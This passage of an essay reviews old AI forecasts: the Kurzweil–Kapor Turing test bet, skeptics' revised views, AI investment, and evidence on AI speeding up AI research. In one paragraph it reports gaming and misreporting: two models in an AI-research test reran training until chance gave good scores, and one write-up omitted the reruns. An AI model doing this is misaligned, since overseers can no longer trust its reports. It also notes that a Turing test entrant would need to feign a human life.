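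The computer must pass both the second and third steps. The third is hard even for a perfect imitation. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass it in 36 cases out of 64, or 56 percent of the time. A session consists of at least three such trials, and the rules leave open how many of them the computer has to win. For a perfect imitation, the chances on the ranking alone are

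at least one success in three trials: 1 − (28/64)³ ≈ 92 percent;

three successes in three trials: (36/64)³ ≈ 18 percent.

A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member, or their stand-ins, is supposed to settle such details, and it should settle this one before any conversations begin.

Each man explained on the Long Bets page why he expected to win. Kapor, in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, perception and emotion is tacit and so never gets into books. A computer that had read a library would be an "idiot savant", he said, and a clever judge would expose it by asking about ordinary human life. He also thought comparing the brain to a computer would one day look as dated as comparing it to a telephone switchboard.

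Kurzweil again relied on reverse engineering the brain. He expected that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections. Once a machine had basic language skills, it could read everything people had written.

Kapor underestimated how much human experience people put into writing. Kurzweil was wrong about the method, since no scanners travel through people's capillaries and machines learned their basic language skills by reading. If he wins the bet, he will have been right about the date for largely the wrong reason, and the stake will go to his foundation.

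The bet was still open in late 2026. Jones and Bergen (2025) describe an experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* in which judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human, but it allowed only five minutes of conversation, and the bet requires two hours. Kurzweil has not tried to claim victory on weak evidence. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he was unimpressed and published a transcript of his own chat with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

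In October 2025, the Metaculus forecasting question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85 percent in Kurzweil's favour. Forecasters on a related question put the first success in a long, adversarial Turing test at May 2029, only months before the deadline. There is also a practical obstacle, because a model that passes has to appear less knowledgeable and write more slowly than it can, and keep up an invented life story for two hours at a time. Companies usually train their models to say that they are AI, so somebody will have to prepare one specially for the test.

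### What the skeptics think now

Hofstadter has changed his mind more than any other skeptic in this dispute. In 2007 he thought it would take centuries for people to live on as software. He was still doubtful about AI in June 2022, when he described in *The Economist* how GPT-3 had answered nonsense questions from him and a colleague. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. A year later he told an interviewer that his beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He had thought that a mind needed loops, in which a system perceives and reacts to itself, and it shook him that a network passing signals in one direction could do so much. He still disliked the results, and in July 2023 he complained in *The Atlantic* that GPT-4's imitation of his prose was nothing like him.

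Brooks has stood by his doubts. On January 1, 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050, and he promised to review them every New Year's Day. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first review. One of his predictions was that the next big thing in AI beyond deep learning (training networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that it was language models and that they had arrived in 2023. That date is within his range, but language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict scorer could mark the prediction wrong.

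Other items on Brooks's list are easier to judge. He expected that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026, and that no affordable product would do so before 2035. Figure's home trials took place in September 2026, so the first date looks very good. Brooks has an advantage over Kurzweil, though, because many of his predictions name the earliest date at which something could happen. Such a prediction fails only if progress is surprisingly fast, and progress in robots has not yet been.

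Lanier no longer rests his case on bad software. In his 2023 *New Yorker* essay "There Is No A.I.", he described language models as a new way of combining what many people have written, and argued that those people should get credit and payment. He had already objected in 2000 to treating computers as beings. Nothing a model can do refutes that objection, but his case is no longer about timing.

The economist John Quiggin has changed his position least. In October 2026 he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). In the subtitle, he says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Holland had made the same comparison at Stanford. The joke was fair in 2000, but AI, unlike fusion power, has since been sold to a billion people.

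### Who paid for it

Reddy doubted that society would invest billions of dollars in machines that exceed human abilities. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. Not all of that is for surpassing people, since the same chips also do routine work such as answering customers' emails, but Reddy still underestimated the amount by a factor of hundreds.

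Moravec had expected each generation of machines to pay for the next, which has happened only in part. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $100 billion a year, a huge sum for such young companies but far less than the cost of the construction. Investors are paying the rest in the hope of earnings from later models. If they lose that hope, progress could slow for reasons unrelated to how hard intelligence is to build. This is roughly what Brown and Duguid meant when they told forecasters not to count society out.

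### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's feedback loop depends on AI making AI research faster. Hanson's economic evidence dates from before computers did research. They now do some of it, and the evidence on whether this speeds up AI research is mixed.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own measurements of how well its models predict text before they receive any further training. If a model gives probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, its log-perplexity is

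the average of −log p over all the pieces,

so a lower number means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

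An intelligence explosion might begin with a sudden bend like this, but the bend could have more ordinary causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. The flat part of the curve therefore understates earlier progress and makes the recent part look steeper. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

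A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up this first stage of training, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect almost at once. If so, the curve should flatten again when the backlog runs out, whereas a real feedback loop should keep it steep or make it steeper.

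Other measures are inconclusive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. But the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) says that two broad indexes of capability show no bend like the one in OpenAI's data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

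In a direct test of research ability, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and accounting for that reduces the figure to 15 percent. Fable's method did not help.

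Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable's notes described as fishing. Sol's write-up left the reruns out. A laboratory that used them as researchers would have to check all their work, which would take up much of the time they were supposed to save. Newer models that probably remembered the published method still could not match it, so a lack of ideas was not their only difficulty.

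This is good evidence that AI could not yet run the loop by itself in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence against a speed-up. Epoch compared two attempts with one human success, and most ideas that human researchers try also fail. Assistants who can't lead a project can still make its leaders much faster by writing their code and running their experiments. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast". The two findings are consistent if AI is speeding up human researchers without replacing them, but nobody outside the laboratories has the data to say by how much.

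### Errors in the other direction

In 1999 the best-known forecasters mostly expected things too soon, but over the past two years the usual mistake has been to expect them too late. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and the "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed by July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he predicted a best score of only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models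 reached 94 percent in September.

Eighteen months is a short period, and progress happened to be fast during it. Forecasts about home robots or virtual reality, scored over the same months, would probably turn out too optimistic. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined Dreyfus and Searle as well as Kurzweil, and found that experts on every side tend to be overconfident.

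Kurzweil's main date, 2029, is still ahead. Computers may well be passing valid Turing tests routinely by then, as he predicted. Scoring his forecast that most people will believe machines' claims to be conscious will require deciding what counts as "most people" and as believing. Kurzweil's own scoring of his predictions for 2009 is a good reason to agree on those criteria beforehand.
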